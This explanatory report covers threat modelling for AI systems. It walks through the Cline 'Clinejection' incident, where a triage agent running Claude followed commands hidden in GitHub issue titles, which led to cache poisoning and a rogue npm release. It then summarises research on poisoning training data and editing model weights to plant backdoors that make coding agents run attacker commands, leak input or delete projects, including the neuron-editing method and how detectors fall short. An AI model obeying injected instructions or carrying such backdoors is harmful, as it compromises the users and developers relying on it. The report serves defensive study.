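# Threat modelling for AI systems: supply chains, autonomous agents and human factors

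## What is a threat model, and what must one for AI contain?

A threat model is a structured account of a system, what could go wrong with it, and the planned response. Software engineers usually write one while a product is still being designed, when flaws are easy to correct, and revisit it as the product changes. AI products also need a threat model, and it must cover more than the AI model itself. A company that deploys a language model also depends on training data it did not collect, on other firms' software, and on employees who act on the model's output. Problems can start in any of these places even if the company's own code has no faults.

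The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn from an ordinary program. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's magazine for programmers, works through the example of a fictional company whose sales staff send accounting files from their laptops to a central server. The server stores the figures in a database and produces a weekly report.

The assets are the things of value to the company, here the figures, the customers' details and the report itself. A threat is anything that could harm an asset, "malicious or otherwise" (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999, *The threats to our products*). In the sales system, for example, a salesperson could overwrite an old file to hide a suspicious sale. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes a threat possible, such as a server that accepts the new file and keeps no copy of the old one. The attacker is whoever would exploit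 the weakness, which could be the salesperson, an insider with database access, or a rival firm that sets up a fake server to collect the files. A control is a measure that makes the threat less likely or less harmful, such as a login check or a log of changes. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different rights or reliability. In this system it runs between the laptops and the server.

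### From a diagram to a set of controls

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team should do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

Teams usually answer the question of what they are building with a data flow diagram, in which circles stand for running programs, parallel lines for files and databases, rectangles for people and systems outside the design, arrows for data moving between them, and dotted lines for trust boundaries. Hernan and colleagues drew the sales system twice. Their first diagram showed data flowing into the database but nobody reading it, because the customer had not mentioned any readers. The second added readers, since a person who can read a database can also leak it. It also replaced the accounting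 software on the laptops with a plain rectangle, because an attacker can contact the server without using the company's software, so the server's designers can assume nothing about what is beyond the trust boundary.

To find threats, the team goes through a checklist for each element of the drawing. Kohnfelder and Garg's checklist, STRIDE, is named after the initials of six threat types, each of which is the failure of a property the system should have. Here are the six as questions about the sales database.

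| Threat type | Property that fails | Question about the sales database |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Can someone pass as a salesperson, or as the program that writes to the database? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Can someone alter or delete figures without permission? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Can a salesperson replace old figures and later deny it? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Can a competitor or a curious employee read customers' card numbers? |
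| Denial of service | Availability | Can someone fill the database until it accepts no new records? |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Can a person with the right to add figures gain the right to change everyone's? |

Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service threaten the database itself. Spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege concern the people and programs that reach it, and a team that works strictly element by element would record these threats under those people and programs. The types also overlap. For example, Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that someone who gains an administrator's rights can then tamper with data. The overlap matters less than it might seem because the label is mainly used to find a remedy. Disclosure calls for access rules or encryption, as in Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), while tampering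 calls for something that reveals changes, such as a digital signature. Hernan and colleagues judge any control by whether it would stop the threat and whether people in that situation would use it.

Then the team checks its work. Suppose every salesperson now signs each file digitally, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed on its way to the server. Hernan and colleagues checked their design against a list of known attacks and found one they had missed. A salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could send the same file twice, with a genuine signature each time, and double the recorded sales. A unique number on each file would expose the duplicate, but nothing in the original description of the system showed that one was needed.

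Threat modelling does not prove that a system is secure. A team repeats the process until it is comfortable with the threats that remain. Components that are safe separately may still be unsafe when combined.

An attack tree starts from what the attacker wants, whereas STRIDE starts from the parts of a system. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a physical safe as its example. The root is the goal of opening the safe, and below it are four alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place. These are OR branches, since any one of them is enough. An AND branch needs all of its steps. For example, to overhear the combination, a thief must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

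Once the analyst has estimated a cost for each attack at the tips of the tree, the cost of the goal follows by simple arithmetic:

- cost of an OR branch = the cheapest of its alternatives
- cost of an AND branch = the sum of its steps

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000. The thief switches to the next cheapest method, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs to make threats. Strengthening one branch helps only until another becomes cheaper. Schneier found the same pattern in PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about the length of the encryption key, but an attacker could much more easily record the victim's keystrokes. A company that worries only about how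 well its AI model resists manipulation may be making a similar mistake.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

Suppose the sales company adds an AI assistant. A manager types a question in plain English, and the assistant looks up the figures, drafts the weekly report and emails it to the directors. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

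Some parts of this system existed before the company was involved. The training data is the large body of text from which a developer built the model. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training produced and that determine how the model responds. The company has probably never seen the training data, and its staff could not tell what the model will do by looking at the weights.

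When the manager asks a question, the application assembles a prompt, a single text that contains the company's standing instructions, the question and other material that might help with the answer. This material includes retrieved documents, which in this case are passages that a search program selected from the sales files as relevant. It may also include memory, meaning notes that the assistant saved in earlier sessions. The prompt also describes the tools the model can use, such as a database query or an email function. When the model calls a tool, the application adds the tool's output to the prompt and the model continues from there.

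Tools turn the assistant into an agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through those tools. An agent needs an identity, usually a secret key or token that it uses to log in to the database and the mail server. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends separate keys for every agent. Anyone who steals an agent's key can do whatever the agent is allowed to do, and those actions will appear in the logs as the trusted agent's own.

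Most of these parts come from suppliers. The AI supply chain is everything a deployed AI system takes from others: data, model weights, software packages, tools and hosted services. The system's output then goes to people who act on it. In the sales company, these are the directors, who may set bonuses or close a branch based on a report that no person wrote.

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, because assumptions about trust build up there unnoticed. In the sales company's diagram, for example, the dotted line used to separate the laptops from the server, but now text from both sides ends up in one prompt. Microsoft also expands the list of assets to include users' trust in the output and the integrity of the instructions and of the agent's actions.

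### Four assumptions that weaken

The same guidance contrasts AI with the software for which threat modelling was developed, which had known code paths, predictable inputs and outputs, and fairly stable ways of failing. The contrast is partly overdrawn. Microsoft writes that traditional threat modelling assumes complete mitigation of risks, but in 2006 Hernan and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, told programmers to expect some threats to remain. Four other assumptions of traditional threat modelling do weaken when applied to AI, to varying degrees.

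An LLM has no mechanism for keeping data separate from instructions. In a conventional database, programmers can enforce this separation by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. An LLM only predicts the next token from all the text so far, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often through a document or web page, that the model follows as an instruction. In the article's example, a recruitment tool uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may comply.

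The sales assistant has the same weakness. A salesperson could write an instruction in a file's comments column to leave a certain sale out of the report. The login is valid, the signature is genuine and the file number is unique, so the file passes every control from the earlier threat model. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training models to give it less weight. David C doubts that any such measure will ever remove the weakness completely. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar judgement six months later from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

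This changes what an arrow in a threat model diagram means. Security analysts used to distinguish data flow, the movement of information, from control flow, the order in which a program carries out instructions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 permission systems for agents, treats both as "task flow". David C judges the potential damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

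**An LLM can give different outputs for the same input.** If a server rejects a malformed file today, a tester can expect it to reject the same file tomorrow. LLMs are less predictable because they usually pick each token partly at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that their answers can vary even when the operator switches the randomness off. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a commentary on that work, 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

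The cause is rounding. A computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, so the order of the additions matters. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number and version of the processors. Engineers can work on this source of variation, but an agent's actions also depend on the rest of its prompt and the state of the systems around it.

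A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. A harmful response that occurs once in a million requests has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily.

**Components and permissions can change after release.** An Android app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent has no equivalent point at which its permissions can be settled. Its user sets the task in ordinary language and may change it halfway through, and the agent may pick up further instructions as it works. The permissions it needs change with the task. Its components can change too. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agents that create sub-agents,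 and tools that load new software packages while running. Microsoft attributes changes in AI systems' behaviour to learning from data, but in most LLM products the weights stay the same between updates, and the day-to-day changes come from memory, documents and tools. A system diagram drawn at launch can therefore be out of date even if the company has not changed its own code.

A threat model for AI must cover accidental harm as well as attacks. Threat modellers have habitually focused on attackers, although Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 definition of a threat covered accidents, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes human error and technical failure in its entry for *threat source*. This habit was workable while software mostly did what its programmers had written, but an agent can do damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. The Australian Signals Directorate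 gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they require a restart.

People add to the risk without meaning any harm. Microsoft lists users mistaking the system for an expert, using its output for purposes it was never meant for, and over-relying on it, which means accepting its output or actions with less checking than the error rate and stakes call for. If the sales assistant gets a total wrong and the directors close a branch because of it, the company suffers a serious loss without an attacker. The six STRIDE questions about the database don't cover whether the directors check the figures.

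## What does an attack through suppliers, agents and people look like?

The sales company is fictional, but in February 2026 the real firm behind Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, suffered an attack that involved an AI agent, a supplier's shared storage and several human mistakes. Someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which was available for about eight hours and installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who downloaded it. The attack did little damage, but the company and the researcher who had warned it both published detailed accounts, so outsiders can trace most of the steps.

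### From an issue report to the release system

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing software. Anyone with a free account can open an issue, a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 the developers added an agent to sort new issues and write first replies. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude and ran inside a workflow, a script that GitHub runs on a temporary computer when a certain event occurs. This workflow ran when someone opened an issue.

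The workflow copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt and gave Claude a shell, a tool that can run any command on the temporary computer. A stranger could therefore put an instruction in a title and hope that Claude would carry it out. Adnan Khan, who found this weakness, tested it on a copy of the project and reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that Claude followed the planted instruction in every attempt.

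The maintainers had restricted the workflow so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was the key for using Claude. A reviewer of those permissions might reasonably have expected nothing worse than a stolen key and some vandalised issues.

An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting workflow could use GitHub's cache to attack another Cline workflow, which built and published test versions of the company's products every night. The cache stores files so that workflows don't have to download the same software every time. Workflows on a project's main branch share one cache, and any of them can write to it, even if its script never mentions caching. The attacker could therefore leave altered files there. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow would load them and run the attacker's code, giving it access to Cline's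 publishing credentials.

An attacker could not replace the cached files directly, because workflows cannot overwrite a cache entry and the issue-sorting workflow had no permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, so the attacker could add junk until the genuine files were deleted and then store altered ones under the same names. GitHub used to delete these entries once every 24 hours, but on 20 November 2025 it began doing so immediately, which according to Khan cut the work to minutes. Cline added its agent a month later, and the agent's safety then depended partly on how GitHub, a supplier, managed its cache.

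Anyone who stole the credentials for Cline's nightly test releases could also publish ordinary releases to every user. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's code editor extension, tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to a single product. npm, the public registry that supplied the command-line program, ties a token to a package, but Cline used the same package for test and ordinary releases.

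### The unanswered report

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to Cline's security address. Khan wrote again on 8 January, sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January and emailed once more on 7 February. The only reply was a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, 39 days after the first report, and the maintainers removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

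Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms both the delay and the half-hour repair. The quick repair suggests that technical difficulty had little to do with the delay. Cline has not explained who was supposed to read the reports. It has since promised a formal process with deadlines and active monitoring of the security address, which suggests that it had no such process before.

Someone else had probably used the weakness before Khan published. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI tool to search archives of GitHub activity and found a hostile issue from 28 January (UTC), twelve days before the disclosure. It came from an account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own services. About five minutes after opening the issue, its author closed it and changed the title to "user error".

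The wording closely resembled tests that Khan had been running since 2 January on the public copy of the project. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, a summary of a news report, quotes a later statement in which Khan said that another person found the demonstration there and used it to obtain Cline's credentials. So a working example of the attack was public even though the report was private. Hiding the copy might only have delayed an attack, since another security company, Aikido, had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration. Still, Khan's choice of a public test site was one of the human causes, along with Cline's silence. If Bargury's dates are right, the public disclosure on 9 February was not.

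### The token that still worked

Removing the workflows did not protect credentials that an attacker might already have copied, so on 9 February the maintainers also began replacing them. They succeeded with the two marketplaces, but on npm they deleted the wrong token. They then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but did not list the exposed token.

The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline. On 11 February the company replied that it had revoked every earlier token and found no unauthorised releases, and that users did not need to do anything. Trying the old token would have shown whether it still worked. Cline later told Khan that it should have looked into the warning more carefully, and it now requires staff to check the credential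 itself, for example by testing that it no longer works.

A second safeguard, Cline's use of trusted publishing, also failed. With trusted publishing, npm accepts a release from the project's own GitHub workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived credential. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, inferred from npm's records that the maintainers had never switched off the older token-based method, so anyone with a long-lived token could still publish without going through the workflow. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting the older method once trusted publishing is in place.

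At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. The security firm StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later, according to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). The release had come from a user account instead of the GitHub workflow, and it lacked the signed record of origin that accompanied legitimate releases. Users without that kind of monitoring had no warning. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, Cline published a corrected version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30. Cline also revoked the right token that day. Likhith put the number of downloads at about 4,000, a figure that can include downloads by automated build systems as well as by people.

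### Damage and remaining doubts

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous version only in its version number and one added line, which installed OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but it can run commands and read files on its owner's computer. Likhith warned that it sets up a permanent background service that an attacker could use to keep access to the machine. Plate said the release installed OpenClaw without starting that service, and thought the attack was more like a prank. Plate's reading fits the single added line better. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's security staff noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

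The official advisory rates the severity of what the release did as low, but Bargury considers the severity as high as it gets because of what the thief could have released. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts Cline's users at more than five million, and a malicious update to the editor extension would have reached many of them automatically. If the attacker took the marketplace tokens in late January, they could have published such an update until 9 February. Cline's audit traced every extension release from the period to an authorised run.

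Cline has confirmed that the agent was vulnerable, that its npm token was compromised, that staff deleted the wrong token and that an outsider used the one they had missed. It has not confirmed how the thief got the token. It describes the route through the cache only as something an attacker "could" do.

The evidence that someone took this route is circumstantial but strong. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of a tool that Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. The hostile issue that Bargury recovered was opened three days before the first failure. But the attacker deleted the script that the issue led to, and Bargury could not recover it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* therefore says that an unknown actor "reportedly" took this route, while The Hacker News treats it as fact.

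The attacker's identity is unknown. Bargury believes the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards, because it had also probed a test project that another company had set up for bounty hunters. The harmless payload fits this theory, but installing unrequested software on strangers' computers fits it less well.

### Boundaries and the teams responsible

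Cline has not published a threat model for this system. In a larger company, several teams would typically share the work, as in this table.

| Link in the attack | Trust boundary | STRIDE type | Team that would normally model it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An issue title leads Claude to run a command | Public to the project's automation | Elevation of privilege | AI security |
| Altered files reach the nightly workflow through the cache | Low-privilege to high-privilege workflow | Tampering | Build engineering |
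| The attacker copies the publishing tokens | Release system to the outside world | Information disclosure | Build engineering |
| Staff leave the private report unanswered | Outside researcher to company | No clear match | Incident response |
| Staff delete the wrong token | Company to npm | No clear match | Credential management |
| The attacker publishes under Cline's name | Outside world to npm | Spoofing | Release management |
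| Users install the release | Supplier to customer | Tampering | The customer's software purchasing or IT staff |

A review of the model alone would have found the first link in the attack, since Claude followed the instruction every time Khan tried. (Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.) But Claude's behaviour would not have shown that a more privileged workflow read from the same cache, so the reviewer would probably have rated the problem by the agent's own modest permissions. A model that resisted such instructions more often would have made the attack less likely to work, but the route through the cache would have remained.

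Reviewing only the packages would have found nothing until the attack was almost over. When Cline compared the npm releases from the original exposure window with its source code, it found no unauthorised versions. Version 2.3.0 looked suspicious, but by then it was already public. A scanner that looked only for known malware might still have passed it, because OpenClaw isn't malware.

Staff procedures are the hardest case, because a prompt reply in early January would probably have prevented the attack. But that would have been partly luck, since the weakness had existed for eleven days before Khan reported it and the company would have relied on a friendly outsider finding it first. A reviewer of procedures would also have seen that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, a safeguard Cline mentioned to Khan on 10 February, but the stolen token let its holder publish on npm without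 that approval.

A data flow diagram of the whole system could have shown the connection, but only if someone knew to draw it. In the Microsoft example, Hernan and colleagues' first diagram left out the people who read the database. Similarly, anyone who drew Cline's workflows from their scripts would have missed that the issue-sorting agent could write to the cache, because its script didn't mention caching. They would have drawn an arrow from the cache to the nightly release but none from the agent to the cache. To add the missing arrow, a reviewer had to know GitHub's cache rules, and to see why it mattered, they also had to know that strangers could steer the agent. Snyk notes a similar split in security tools, with prompt injection scanners that don't look for altered caches and guides to securing build systems that don't account for attacks written in ordinary English.

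In an attack tree, this route would be an AND branch, where every step must succeed, so defenders needed to block only one. Cline has since blocked several by removing the issue-sorting workflows, no longer using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and publishing to npm only with short-lived credentials. Khan also recommended using separate packages and publishing accounts for nightly releases, and denying shell access to any agent that sorts issues.

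Removing shell access would not make every such workflow safe. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a GitHub workflow in which a model only writes a summary of each issue. The workflow then inserts that summary into a command that posts it as a comment, so an attacker can still write an issue that makes the workflow run a command of their choosing. The study also found a related weakness in Google's example workflow for sorting issues with its model Gemini, where text from strangers can influence a later step that has greater privileges.

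## How can training data and model weights carry an attack?

In the Cline attack, a stranger had to get an instruction into Claude's prompt. An attacker can instead tamper with the model, so that the harmful behaviour is already in the weights when a company installs it. The usual aim is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd string of characters, a date or a file path. Researchers call the resulting action the payload.

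An attacker can tamper with a model at four points. The first is pretraining, when the developer trains the model on a huge amount of web text. The second is the later training on smaller datasets, which teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. The developer saves the resulting weights in a file called a checkpoint. The third point comes if the developer publishes the checkpoint, because other people can then download it, fine-tune it (train it further) and publish their own versions. The fourth is the checkpoint file itself, since anyone with write access can change the weights directly.

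### How a model learns a backdoor

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. During training, a program repeatedly gives the model some text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. If an attacker plants documents in which gibberish always follows a strange string, these adjustments train the model to predict gibberish after that string. Clean documents hardly ever contain the string, so training on them does little to reverse this. The model ends up with what Microsoft (2026) describes as a conditional instruction: "If you see this trigger phrase, perform this malicious activity". The behaviour is stored in the weights, so the checkpoint contains no malicious program for an antivirus scanner to find.

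Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. Running more tests helps find a fault that occurs randomly once in a million requests, but not one that needs a particular string. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has 8 million billion possible three-token triggers, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 250 years to try them all. Testers can guess at likely triggers instead. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, describes an agent that passes every relevant test but runs an attacker's command once it encounters the date 1 January 2027. A tester who thought to set the computer's clock forward would expose that backdoor.

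Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove one.

### Web text for pretraining

Anyone who can publish or edit a web page can change what enters this data until a crawler copies the page, which may be years before a company buys the finished model. The buyer usually cannot inspect the data, because most commercial developers keep it private, and even a public collection is far too large to read.

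In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

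The researchers then measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poисoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

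This backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger, which STRIDE would class as denial of service. The backdoor did not leak data, run commands or get around safety rules, and the researchers measured it before any of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on existing models. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In another, they poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most, but the attacker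 needed access to the fine-tuning data.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could produce a more dangerous attack. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. Since the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, the same command can serve almost any purpose.

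One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear naturally on Anthropic's machines. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with this trigger. That figure overstates the danger of a single request. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 8% would produce it. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figure on the same measure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it.

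The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, and they never issued the command on a standard set of clean command-line prompts. The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent achieved only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. The 92.7% came from ordinary-looking prose, such as a programmer's note, that stated the rule as a fact. A filter that looks for fake conversations would miss this more effective version.

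The two studies together do not show that 250 web pages can hijack a commercial agent. The 0.1% dose in the second study was about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. The low-dose result comes from a single training run, and a dose twenty times larger did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so the exact figure means little. Hu and colleagues did not test low doses with the more effective file-path trigger.

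Larger models, however, were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to train one from scratch to test this.

### Data for later training and downloaded checkpoints

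Fewer people can write to the data used in later training. They include the developer's staff, outside contractors and contributors to public datasets. Strangers can sometimes add to it too, because developers train new models on recordings of agents using live websites, and those recordings can include a hostile page. Attackers can tamper with the data until the developer finishes training, and again whenever a customer fine-tunes the model. A customer that does its own fine-tuning can at least read the dataset, which may have thousands of examples rather than billions.

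A customer that downloads a fine-tuned checkpoint gets only the weights. The checkpoint's publisher could have trained it on anything, and so could whoever made the version the publisher started from. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Northeastern University and Microsoft that shares three authors with the post, measures one such attack in detail.

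The attacker fine-tunes a free model and publishes it as an improved version. To build the training set, the researchers started with about 2,400 recordings of a larger model solving coding tasks correctly. They made poisoned copies in which the trigger appears in a tool's output, such as the contents of a file, and the agent's next step includes a harmful command. They also added matching copies without the trigger, in which the agent carries on with its task. These clean copies teach the model to react to the trigger and ignore the surrounding text.

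One payload deleted the user's project, another leaked every command the user typed, and a third let the attacker connect to the machine. In the last two cases, the agent still finished the user's task.

Syros and colleagues tested models with 4 and 9 billion weights on five public software projects that were not in the training set. When they added one poisoned recording for every two clean originals, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the model and payload. With one for every four, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. They tried ratios of one in ten or fewer only with the command-leaking payload, and the attack never worked on the new projects. The method therefore suits an attacker who controls a checkpoint or most of a dataset, and would probably fail for a contributor who slips a few examples into a large collection.

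A buyer comparing benchmark scores could even choose the backdoored model over the original. Poisoning lowered the smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, from 31.0% to 24.1%. After a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, it scored 35.6%, higher than the original. The attack's success rate also rose slightly, to 96.2%. The larger model recovered less, scoring 54.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, before the attack and 47.3% at the end, largely because it ran out of time more often.

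The backdoor also worked in software that was not used in training. The recordings came from Claude Code, one of several programs that connect a model to tools. The attack succeeded in about three-quarters of trials in Pi, a rival program. In OpenAI's Codex, it succeeded in 37% of trials with the smaller model and 63% with the larger.

In this attack, the model writes in its reasoning that it has recognised the trigger, and then issues the command. When the researchers left such remarks out of the training data, the attack's success rate on new projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A program that reads an agent's reasoning could therefore catch the attack before the command runs, although an attacker might find less obvious wording.

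### Edits to the weights

An attacker with write access to a model's checkpoint can edit the weights directly, without poisoning any training data. The attacker might be an insider, or an outsider who has broken into a publisher's account, a storage system or the software that deploys the model. This attack remains possible for as long as the model is in use.

Zeng and colleagues showed that changing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to make a model write a payload when a trigger appears. A neuron is a small unit inside the model that responds to certain patterns in the text so far and makes certain next tokens more likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on normal text. The researchers found dormant neurons in the model's last layer and changed them to produce the payload one token at a time. The first neuron responds to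 the trigger and makes the payload's first token more likely. The second responds to the trigger followed by that token and makes the next token more likely, and so on, so a payload of seven tokens needs seven neurons.

The arithmetic of the neuron makes this sort of switch easy to build. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

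Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, and g and u are the neuron's lists of weights. Each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the basic version of the attack, g and u are identical, and the attacker chooses them so that the score g·h is positive when the neuron should fire and negative otherwise. A score of 10 gives an activation of about 100, while a score of −10 gives about 0.005. When the activation is large, the neuron's output weights make one token much more likely.

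The researchers used 23 example sessions to edit seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model built for command-line work. The edited model predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of sessions with the trigger and in none without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

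These rates come from recorded sessions. The researchers checked whether the model would predict each token of the payload, given the tokens before it. The standard payload only printed a harmless message. The researchers say tests in which the edited models act freely are still needed. They also call the backdoor invisible to benchmarks, which is nearly right. The edited Qwen models each completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original. With one attempt at each task, that difference could easily be chance.

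The core idea for the Microsoft researchers' hidden backdoor technique came from an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, in February 2026. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify such edits. Zeng and colleagues gave two agents 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, one at a time, with two hours for each and no original to compare it with. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints but would not give a verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the edited checkpoints and cleared 93% of the clean ones. An alarm from either agent was good evidence of tampering, since both rarely flagged a clean model. A "clean" verdict from Opus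 was much weaker evidence, because it also cleared 41% of the edited checkpoints.

The researchers also built an automatic detector, based partly on what the agents had looked for, such as neurons with unusually large or small weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand on a public site had such an edit, the detector would raise roughly a hundred false alarms for every edited checkpoint it caught. The edited checkpoints in the test came from the same three models and editing method as those used to build the detector, so its performance on other edits is unknown.

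Reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals, according to a Microsoft Research blog post quoted by Pogorelec and written by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers. If a company expects an exact copy, any difference is a warning sign. A fine-tuned version is harder to judge, but the pattern of changes can help, because planted neurons change a few weights a lot, whereas legitimate fine-tuning makes small changes to many. The comparison would probably miss a checkpoint like the one Syros and colleagues made, because its backdoor came from fine-tuning.

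### What hashes, signatures and scans establish

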